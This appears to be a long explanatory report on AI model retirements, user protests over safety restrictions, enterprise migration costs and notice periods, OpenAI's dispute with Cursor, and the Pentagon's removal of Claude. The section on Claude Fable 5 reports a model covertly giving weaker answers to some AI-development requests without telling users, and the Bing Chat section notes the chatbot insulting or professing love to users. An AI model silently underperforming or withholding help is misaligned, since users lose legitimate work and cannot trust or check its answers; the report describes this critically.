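Only o3's users got close to the several months that Platformer had recommended. But a general rule gives users some warning before OpenAI sets a date, because they can expect to lose their model soon after OpenAI releases two newer generations. The rule also normally keeps the generation just before the newest in service, so OpenAI can return users to it if the newest model proves faulty.

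The announcement set off another protest. Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) reported hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 Sol. Many users objected because they valued the quality of its work. TechRadar quoted one who called GPT-5.6 the last great writing model and another who said it was the only one usable for cybersecurity research, and none of the comments it quoted mentioned companionship. But ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* also reported that one person said the model's retirement felt like losing a friend.

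GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, while the original GPT-5 lasted 190 days on most plans. People can become attached to a model even when it is available only briefly. Some grew attached to Lee Luda in under three weeks, and users began to mourn GPT-5.6 less than a year after its release. Frequent retirements may leave fewer people attached to any one model, since they have less time to get used to it, but the same people may go through the loss more often.

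According to ASCII.jp, some Reddit users proposed that OpenAI keep old models available but limit their use or charge extra for them. Whether this could work depends on how many people would pay, because a provider has to keep machines ready for a model even when few people use it. If that costs $1 million a month, the share per subscriber would be $10 with 100,000 subscribers but $200 with 5,000. A small group of very attached users is therefore the hardest to serve at a price they can afford.

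### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's users have become attached to particular models too. In August 2025, five days before the launch of GPT-5, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 models that Anthropic had shut down. Platformer reported that one speaker credited Claude 3 Sonnet with shaping much of their life. Anthropic had announced the retirement about two months before shutting off access. The mourners held a ceremony to resurrect the model, but there was no public campaign on the scale of #keep4o.

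On 4 November 2025 Anthropic published commitments on how it would retire models. It promised to preserve the weights, write a report on each deprecated model, and interview the model. The interviews cover the model's perspective on its own retirement, because Anthropic thinks models may have interests that matter morally. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also lists the loss to users who value a particular model among the drawbacks of retiring it.

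Preserving a retired model's weights doesn't help someone who misses the model unless the company decides to run it again. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-5.6 is blunter, but under both policies most users lose their model and have to use a newer one.

Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reported that the company kept the model available to paying users and gave it a weekly newsletter of essays, citing user demand among its reasons. This goes further than anything OpenAI did for GPT-4o after February 2026, but Anthropic can't easily do the same for every model. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

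## When users push back against safety restrictions

Users protest new safety restrictions as well as the loss of a model, and several companies have loosened a restriction within days or weeks.

A company may back down on a safety restriction because it blocked harmless uses along with harmful ones, or because the restriction was reasonable but came without warning. The company may also drop a sound restriction just because users dislike it, which brings back the original danger.

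### Bing Chat's turn limits

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. Most early users liked it, but Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot insulted some people and told others it loved them. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which the model could lose track of which question it was answering or copy the user's tone.

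On Friday 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and its reply) and each user to 50 turns a day, and announced the limits that day in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. Users also found that Bing would no longer discuss itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Microsoft's announcement didn't mention this.

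Microsoft defended the limits by noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That figure doesn't show how many people the five-turn limit cut off, because it counts only much longer conversations. The limit was also just a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen problems. Some margin made sense while engineers worked on the fault, but a limit this low also stopped many ordinary conversations.

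Testers complained, and four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that many users had asked for longer chats, and that internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions. Popular Science, however, noted that people in India had complained about similar behaviour during a public test in November 2022.

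One extra turn made little difference. Microsoft raised the limits further over the following months while it fixed the underlying problem. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what. By 1 June, 104 days after the first limits, users could have 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day, as Okemwa reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

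The evidence suggests that Microsoft had a sound reason for the limits but set them too low. It also said in a later update that it had changed some behaviours that "unnecessarily constrained responses". Complaints probably sped up the first increase, but later increases may have been due as much to the repairs.

### Replika's erotic role-play

Replika, a companion app made by the San Francisco company Luka, had 2 million users in March 2023, including 250,000 subscribers, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). Subscribers could make the chatbot their romantic partner, and many engaged in erotic role-play with it. In early February, Luka removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. The chatbots began to turn down sexual messages with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

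Accounts differ on the reason for the removal. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika to stop using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people (Pollina and Coulter, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, 2023). *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treats the removal as a response to that order. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Tong that neither Italy nor investors had anything to do with it, and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. Motherboard reported that some users, including people who had told the app they were underage, had already complained in 2021 of unwanted sexual advances from their chatbots.

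Users protested on Reddit and Facebook and asked for refunds. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. One user, Andrew McCarroll, told Tong that Luka had "basically lobotomized" his Replika. The Decoder quoted users who said the filter sometimes blocked affectionate messages that weren't sexual.

On 24 March, 49 days after the Italian order, Luka let only users who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version. Kuyda acknowledged that the chatbots had lost their personality and that the abrupt change had hurt people. Luka also planned a separate app for romance. The company told Business Insider (2023) that it was offering only "version history" and would not support erotic content in future. But Travis Butterworth, who considered himself married to his Replika, switched to the old version and found it immediately sexual again.

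Kuyda said the next day that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). This figure may understate demand for switching back, because many users may not have heard of the option yet and only subscribers had been able to use the role-play feature. For example, if 2% of 2 million users switched back and all of them were subscribers, they would make up 16% of subscribers.

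Luka's partial restoration fits the view that its main mistake was acting without notice. The company kept the restriction for new users, who had never had the feature, and made an exception for people who had already built a relationship around it. But the restriction was also too broad if its purpose was to protect children, because it applied to every adult.

Restoring the old version by sign-up date didn't solve that problem, since a child could also have joined before February. The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, as it announced in *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot “Replika”* (2025). It found that Replika had no age checks at the time of the 2023 order, and that the checks Luka added later were still deficient.

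### What the Replika studies measured

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it had hardly changed in the same weeks of 2022. Posts with terms linked to mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

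These figures show that the removal upset many of the people who posted, but they don't show how many of Replika's 2 million users it harmed. The automated sorting also made mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad, they found that 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the Replika altogether.

Users seem to have missed a familiar character as well as the sexual content. In a survey shortly after the removal, people who felt that their chatbot had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes how users also grieved after an earlier Replika update, in December 2020, erased what the chatbots had learned about them.

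De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. They asked some to imagine an update that made their companion cold towards them, and others to imagine an update that changed nothing. Some participants in each group read that they could return to the old version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn the original companion, from 0 to 100.

| Average mourning score | No option to return | Option to return |
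|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

Offering the old version reduced the sense of loss, but most of it remained. The offer also made people slightly more upset when nothing had changed, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference. The participants only imagined the update, so real users might react differently. None of them read about an update announced in advance, so the experiment can't show whether notice would have helped Replika's users.

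In another experiment, participants mourned slightly more when an update only improved the companion's language skills, and much more when the improved companion could also be in love with hundreds of other people. A company can therefore upset users with a change its engineers consider an improvement.

### ChatGPT's safety routing and adult mode

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic. The routing became a grievance of the #keep4o campaign, whose members wanted GPT-4o to answer their sensitive and emotional messages. In Wu's history of the dispute, OpenAI does not back down on the routing before it retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT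 in February 2026.

OpenAI had announced the routing more than three weeks before Turley's statement, but a general announcement is easy to miss, and users had no say in when it applied to them. There is less evidence on whether OpenAI chose the right conversations to move. In the scripted test by Keeman and Keeman, GPT-5-mini recognised crises more often than GPT-4o, which supports moving people in danger to a newer model. The test doesn't show how often the router moved someone who was merely sad, so the routing may have been sound but unpopular, or it may have caught too many harmless conversations.

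In October 2025 Sam Altman promised to relax a different restriction. He wanted ChatGPT to "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for people who had verified their age, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI first planned to launch this adult mode in December, then delayed it twice. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reported that the company had prioritized other improvements.

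In March 2026 OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that advisers had warned about unhealthy attachment and about suicides linked to chatbots. It adds that failures in age verification could have exposed millions of minors to explicit content. On a service with 800 million weekly users, even a fairly good age check could let that many through. If 5% of users were minors and the check wrongly passed one in ten of them, 4 million minors would get in.

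OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the feature, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). TechSpot reported that the company was also focusing on other products. The ban on erotica therefore stayed in place. OpenAI disappointed adults who had expected the feature but took away nothing they were already using, which made the decision easier than Luka's.

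### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with limits that made it give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. These included requests about training infrastructure and AI chip design, according to a system card passage that Willison quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic was concerned that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and it said the new limits would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

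Fable 5 notified users when it redirected a cybersecurity or biology request to a weaker model, but it didn't notify them of this limit. Anthropic had disclosed the practice only in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that researchers, developers and policy experts objected to the hidden limit within hours. Some of them usually agreed with Anthropic about safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the limit appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

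Anthropic may have hidden the limit because a user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until the model answers. But a researcher who got a poor answer from Fable then couldn't tell whether the cause was the limit or an ordinary mistake. This uncertainty could affect far more work than the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic meant to limit.

About a day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic kept the limit, though Willison thought removing it would have been much better (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026).

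Anthropic changed only whether users could see the limit, which closely fits a complaint about notice. Some critics had objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while preventing others from doing the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic didn't concede that point. Its quick reversal also doesn't show whether the classifier was accurate, because the company published an estimate of how much traffic the classifier would affect but not of how often it would be wrong.

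After the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic added a stricter classifier to address the government's concerns, so users probably have less influence over it.

### Character.AI's rule for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or companions. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and later lowered the limit. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

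Several families had sued Character.AI over harm to their children. One lawsuit came from a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. In September the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to provide information about how their chatbots affect children.

Young users objected to losing their chats, but Character.AI kept the rule. It had given them almost four weeks' notice and restricted only the group it was worried about. Adults could keep chatting as before, so many customers had no reason to protest.

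The rule is the clearest case here of a reasonable but unpopular restriction, though the evidence on its benefits is still limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes an analysis of forum posts about teenagers' overreliance on Character.AI. These posts can show that some teenagers had a serious problem, but not how many did, or whether they were better off after losing access. Some may have lied about their age or moved to another app.

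### Why some restrictions held

| Restriction | Stated reason | Pressure against it | Time to first change | What users got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat: five turns per conversation, 50 a day | Long chats confused the model | Complaints from preview users | 4 days | One extra turn for everyone; 30 turns by June |
| Replika: no erotic role-play | Safety and ethical standards | Protests, refund requests and press coverage | 49 days | The old version, for people who joined before 1 February |
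| ChatGPT: another model answers some sensitive messages | Safety in sensitive conversations | Posts by #keep4o users | No change recorded by February 2026 | Nothing |
| Fable 5: hidden limits on AI development work | Avoid speeding up AI development by people who break the terms | Criticism from researchers, developers and policy experts | About 1 day | Visible notices; the limit stayed |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors | Protecting minors | Objections from young users | No change | Nothing |

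These outcomes seem to have depended more on what the company had to give up than on how many people were affected. Anthropic changed a limit that affected 0.03% of its traffic, while OpenAI retired GPT-4o although 0.1% of its users still chose it every day. Anthropic could show users a notice and keep its restriction, and Microsoft could add one turn without bringing back very long chats. OpenAI would have had to let GPT-4o answer people in distress again while it faced lawsuits over harm to users.

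Legal pressure probably helped the restrictions at OpenAI and Character.AI last, because both companies could expect plaintiffs to use any new harm against them in court. Regulators had a less predictable effect. Luka restored erotic role-play for earlier users even though Italy had threatened it with a fine of up to €20 million. The Italian authority was mainly concerned about children and the use of personal data, so Luka could still offer the old version to adults if it kept children out.

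Who objected also mattered. Many of Fable's critics were well-known researchers whose opinions could influence other customers, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. Replika's subscribers paid Luka directly and could ask for refunds. Character.AI's underage users had less influence, and giving in to them would have exposed the company to more lawsuits. Investors can also push a company towards stricter rules. Tong reported in 2023 that many large venture capital firms avoided businesses connected with pornography, and that Character.AI had raised over $200 million soon after removing such content. Character.AI denied ever supporting pornographic content.

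Users in these cases never got a company to drop a restriction for everyone. Replika users came closest, when Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February. Whether that was a retreat from a sound restriction depends on whether erotic role-play harms the adults who choose it. The studies of Replika measured users' distress after the removal, not the effects of the role-play itself.

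## What breaks when an organisation changes models

Organisations depend on a model differently from the individual users in the last two sections. They build software and working routines around it, and may need to revise these when the model is withdrawn.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Verint, which sells software for customer-service centres, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a product that handles about 5.3 million chats a month. The product uses a set of documents to answer questions, mainly for staff who are helping a customer. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and says it has to replace a model about once a year.

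### The layers built on one model

Verint found little need to rewrite its prompt for a new model. Its engineers tested the prompt they had written for Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, alongside several adapted versions, some written by hand and others produced with automatic tools. None was clearly better. Some of the automatic versions did well on Verint's own questions, partly because the model declined to answer more often, but the improvement disappeared on a public test set. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites other research in which accuracy fell substantially when a prompt was moved to another model unchanged. Verint's product has a narrow job, answering strictly from the documents it receives, which may be why its old prompt still worked.

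Many programs pass a model's answer to a parser, code that expects a fixed format. Verint's product needs XML, with a flag for questions the model can't answer. The company rejected two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they couldn't produce this format consistently. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until engineers added examples to the prompt. The request to the model can also fail. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) points out that GPT-5 accepted "minimal" as a setting for how much to reason, but GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna don't offer it.

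To judge a replacement, an organisation needs test questions and a way to mark the answers. Verint used a language model as the marker and had three people grade a sample by hand. On the company's own questions, the best automatic marker accepted about 90% of right answers, but also 37.5% of wrong ones. Verint corrected for these errors statistically, which left wide margins. It estimated that Qwen3-32B led the old model by 9.8 percentage points, with a likely range of 4 to 16. Customers who kept their tests on OpenAI's platform also had to move them, because OpenAI scheduled its Evals tool to close on 30 November 2026, 11 days before it was due to shut down GPT-5 in the API.

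A customer with a fine-tuned model has to repeat the fine-tuning on a new base model, which is possible only if someone kept the training examples.

Changing models can also break a search index. Many products find relevant documents with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program computes the same kind of list for a question and looks for the passages whose lists are closest. Lists from different embedding models generally aren't comparable, so an organisation that loses its embedding model has to recompute the whole index. With 10 million passages of 500 words each, that means processing 5 billion words. Engineers also have to keep the old index running until the new one is ready, and reset any rule about how close a match must be.

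An organisation can usually change its chat model without rebuilding its search index, because a separate embedding model is used for the index. In 2026, *Deprecation notice*, a list of upcoming OpenAI shutdowns on the company's developer forum, included a correction saying that the embedding model text-embedding-3-small would stay, so its users did not have to rebuild their indexes.

An organisation that uses agents also has to reconsider what it allows the model to do. It might let an agent issue refunds under $50 without approval because the old model handled thousands of them well. That record is weak evidence about a new model, so a cautious manager would bring back human approval for a while and lose the staff time the agent had saved. The change may also require programming work. TecAdmin notes, for example, that GPT-6.1 Terra can use tools only through one of OpenAI's interfaces,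 the Responses API.

Staff learn where a model tends to go wrong and check those places. After a change, those may be the wrong places to check. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one person asked how to get the same performance from newer models, and mentioned founders, teams and copywriters who relied on the old one. Staff without programming experience may also have built automations that the IT department doesn't know about. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of the company's automation platform that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail unless they switched to another model.

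Security and legal approval can rule out the best replacement. Verint considers only models that have passed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability, which left 11 candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the most accurate answers, but it was expensive and unavailable in three of the four regions outside the United States that Verint compared. The company chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files. A customer that loses a model overnight, as Fable 5's customers did, has no time for such checks, so it needs a second model that it has already approved.

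Kim measured how much code these changes take by searching GitHub for open-source projects that had moved off a retired model.

| What the program uses | Share of changes | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Document search | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The figures for the more complex programs are rough. When Kim counted only changes that two people had confirmed by hand, the medians for the last three groups were between 224 and 411 lines. Line counts also leave out the work of testing, getting approval and retraining staff, so a six-line change could still take a company weeks.

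### When a better model breaks what worked

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a company tests both models on the same 1,000 cases, and the old model gets 900 right while the new one gets 930. If the new model fixes 70 of the old model's 100 errors, its other 860 correct answers are among the 900 cases the old model got right. The remaining 40 of those 900 are negative flips, even though the new model got 30 more cases right overall.

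Researchers express those 40 cases in different ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Share of cases the old model got right | 40 ÷ 900 | 4.4% |
| Share of the new model's errors | 40 ÷ 70 | 57% |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the same name for the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model gets wrong, so rates from different papers aren't always comparable. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) defines negative flip impact as the share of the new model's errors that occur on cases the old model got right. In the example, customers would have avoided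 more than half of the new model's errors by keeping the old model.

For an existing customer, the relevant figure is the 4.4%, because it measures how often the new model fails at tasks the old one handled correctly. If a working workflow has ten steps and each breaks independently at that rate, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − (860/900)¹⁰, or about 36.5%. Yet the new model completes a random ten-step workflow 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the old one, assuming each step succeeds independently at the model's average rate. The new model is therefore the better choice for a company starting from scratch, but a company with working software has good reason to be wary of it.

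In practice, flips are unlikely to be independent. A new model might write dates differently, for example, and break every step that reads a date. Fewer workflows would fail overall than if flips were independent, but a company that handles many dates could see most of its workflows fail.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available when a model answers could predict flips, which are cases that worked with the old model but fail with the new one. It found none that worked universally, so customers have to run their old cases through the new model to see which ones break. At a flip rate of 4.4%, a company would need to test about 66 previously working cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip.

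Developers can try to reduce flips during training. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) does this for image classifiers by keeping the old categories clearly separated when the new model learns extra ones. *MUSCLE* (2024) trained an adapter (a small add-on to the model) for language models such as Llama, which reduced flips while mostly keeping the new model's gains. Without the adapter, flips exceeded 60% in the worst cases. Some of the high rates came from summarising, where the scores react to small changes. *MUSCLE* also found more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one, so a customer can't assume that a minor update is safe.

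The 2023 studies of ChatGPT's changing behaviour examined an earlier form of this problem, in which the provider altered a model without changing its name. Customers can now largely avoid such changes by pinning a snapshot.

Verint compared average accuracy and didn't count flips, so its results don't show how many answers got worse for its customers. Most projects seem to test even less. Only 4.5% of the changes Kim collected mentioned an evaluation or regression tests.

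### How much warning customers get

| Provider | Minimum notice | Example from 2026 | What happens on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days | Requests fail |
| Google | An earliest date for stable models; two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days from notice to rerouting | A newer model answers |
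| Microsoft | Dates set model by model | GPT-4.1: six months from deprecation to retirement | Upgrade or errors, depending on the customer's settings |

Anthropic has at times given much more notice than its minimum. In 2025 it gave 181 days' notice before retiring Claude 2 and 189 days' before retiring Claude Opus 3. But the retirements it announced between February and September 2026 all came with 60 to 62 days' notice. OpenAI sometimes gives less notice than its policy suggests, as with GPT-4o, which got three months. GPT-4.1 also got three months.

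Google publishes the earliest date a model might retire, so customers know roughly when to expect a change but may learn the actual date late. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates the notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to 2 November. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Rerouting keeps customers' programs running but changes the answers, speed and price. A customer who missed the notice will see no error message to explain the new model's negative flips.

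Google's retirement dates have also confused customers. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, another thread on Google's forum, developers reported errors saying the model was no longer available. One of them had based a bachelor's thesis on it. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* reports a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on one Google platform and no date on the other.

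Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own date, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* from Change Radar, a service that tracks providers' pages.

The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In mid-2026, OpenAI was directing GPT-5 customers to GPT-5.5, according to a vendor's blog (Private DevOps, 2026). By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 1 December GPT-6.2 Sol. A company that had already moved to GPT-5.5 could stay there, since OpenAI had not yet set a shutdown date for it, but would probably have to move again sooner than one that moved to a later model. The replacement may also cost more. According to TecAdmin, GPT-5 mini's recommended successor costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output.

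Many developers don't use the notice they get. Kim estimates that 82% of the open-source projects' moves away from a retired model came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days. But the two people who checked a sample classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live product, which would make such repairs about a third of all the moves. Some of the rest may have been changes to programs that nobody was using.

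Some failures went unnoticed because the code hid the error. One program that identified dog breeds always returned "Golden Retriever" once its model was no longer available.

Kim concludes that longer notice leads more developers to move in time. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, only 13% moved late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models. By Kim's calculation, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by more than 60%. But that result depends heavily on the Assistants API. Customers had to write new code to replace it, so they may have planned more carefully. For OpenAI models with about six to eight months' notice, between 59% and 97% of changes came late, compared with 79% to 98% for Anthropic's models, which had two to four months' notice. Six months' notice seems to help somewhat, but many developers still wait until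 something breaks. Companies with staff responsible for their software may do better than these projects.

### OpenAI's planned cut-off of Cursor

A provider can also stop serving one customer while everyone else keeps the model. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular AI programming tool, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had used OpenAI's models in training its own.

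OpenAI's usual notice periods for retiring a model didn't apply, because it was ending its contract with Cursor. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days. European law would not have helped a customer in Cursor's position. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) noted that the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but don't cover a provider cutting off a customer.

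Cursor could manage without OpenAI's models because it already offered models from several companies. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, though he had reason to play down the loss. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

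Individual developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through Microsoft or Amazon. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that this would not restore several convenient features that depend on Cursor's own connection to the models.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, which, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Cursor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, also gained access to the GPT-6 models, including Astra.

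OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic relays speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, or that SpaceX hoped to sell it data-centre capacity. Cursor's customers never lost the models, so anyone who rebuilt their work around another model that autumn had not needed to. For the same reason, the case doesn't show how well customers would have coped with the loss.

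### What makes a change cheaper

The simplest precaution is to store the model's name in one place. Kim found that developers had written the name directly into the program in 94% of cases, and in 26% they had to change it in three or more files. TecAdmin recommends keeping it in a single configuration setting so that switching means changing one line, though the new model still needs testing.

Some developers add a routing layer, such as LiteLLM or OpenRouter, which is software that sends requests to several providers through one interface. Only 3% of the changes Kim studied were in programs that already had one. The study's medians don't support Kim's conclusion that a routing layer makes the fix smaller. Programs with a layer needed a median of 20 new lines across four files, compared with eight lines across two files for programs without one. This doesn't show that the layer made the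 fix larger, because programs with a layer may be more complicated. Both groups were about as likely to move late, with 70% of changes coming after shutdown in programs with a layer and 72% in those without.

A routing layer is more useful in an emergency, when it can redirect requests to another company's model within minutes. But the backup model will have negative flips of its own. An organisation that wants a dependable backup has to test both models regularly and keep both approved, which adds to its costs every month even if nothing goes wrong. It also has to track each supplier's retirement schedule. Using several suppliers makes most sense where an outage would be very expensive, or where the organisation needs several models anyway, as Verint did.

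AI tools can do much of the programming needed to change models. OpenAI recommends asking its coding tool Codex to move a project to the new model, and 43% of the changes in Kim's collection listed an AI assistant as co-author. A tool can update the model name and correct rejected settings, but someone still has to decide whether the new answers are acceptable. Without good tests, a faster migration may only expose customers to the negative flips sooner.

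Few developers leave their provider when it retires a model. Among the changes that named a new model, Kim found that 8% switched to a different provider and another 16% added a second one. Most moved to a newer model from the same provider. Developers whose programs had broken were no more likely to leave. Investors and practitioners often describe dependence on a single provider as a business risk, but Kim notes that they haven't measured it. Kim's figures cover open-source projects, so companies may behave differently. Verint, for example, moved its main service from Anthropic to models from other suppliers.

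If companies do mostly stay with their provider, it loses few of them when it retires a model and offers a good successor. Kim argues that providers could therefore give longer notice. But they would then have to run the old model for longer, and Anthropic retires models to free capacity. Low switching rates are a poor guide to sudden withdrawals, because the provider may have no successor ready, and its customers would then have to find another provider or stop work.

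## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon took about eight months to remove Claude from its systems, including classified networks that the military was using in a war. The public record of this removal is the most detailed so far of any organisation giving up a model it relied on, although much of it comes from unnamed staff and from officials with a stake in the outcome.

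Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that the military's own standards should govern the tools it has bought, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

### From the order to the last use

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries. His post barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Michigan Public,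 *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

Reuters has given two dates for the formal designation, which followed in early March. A Reuters report carried by Military Times gives 3 March, while *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives 5 March. Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement from 5 March that the department had "officially informed Anthropic leadership". Both dates could be right if Hegseth made the decision on the 3rd and the department told Anthropic two days later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the designation was narrower than Hegseth's post because contractors could still use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft's lawyers agreed, and the company kept offering Claude to its other customers.

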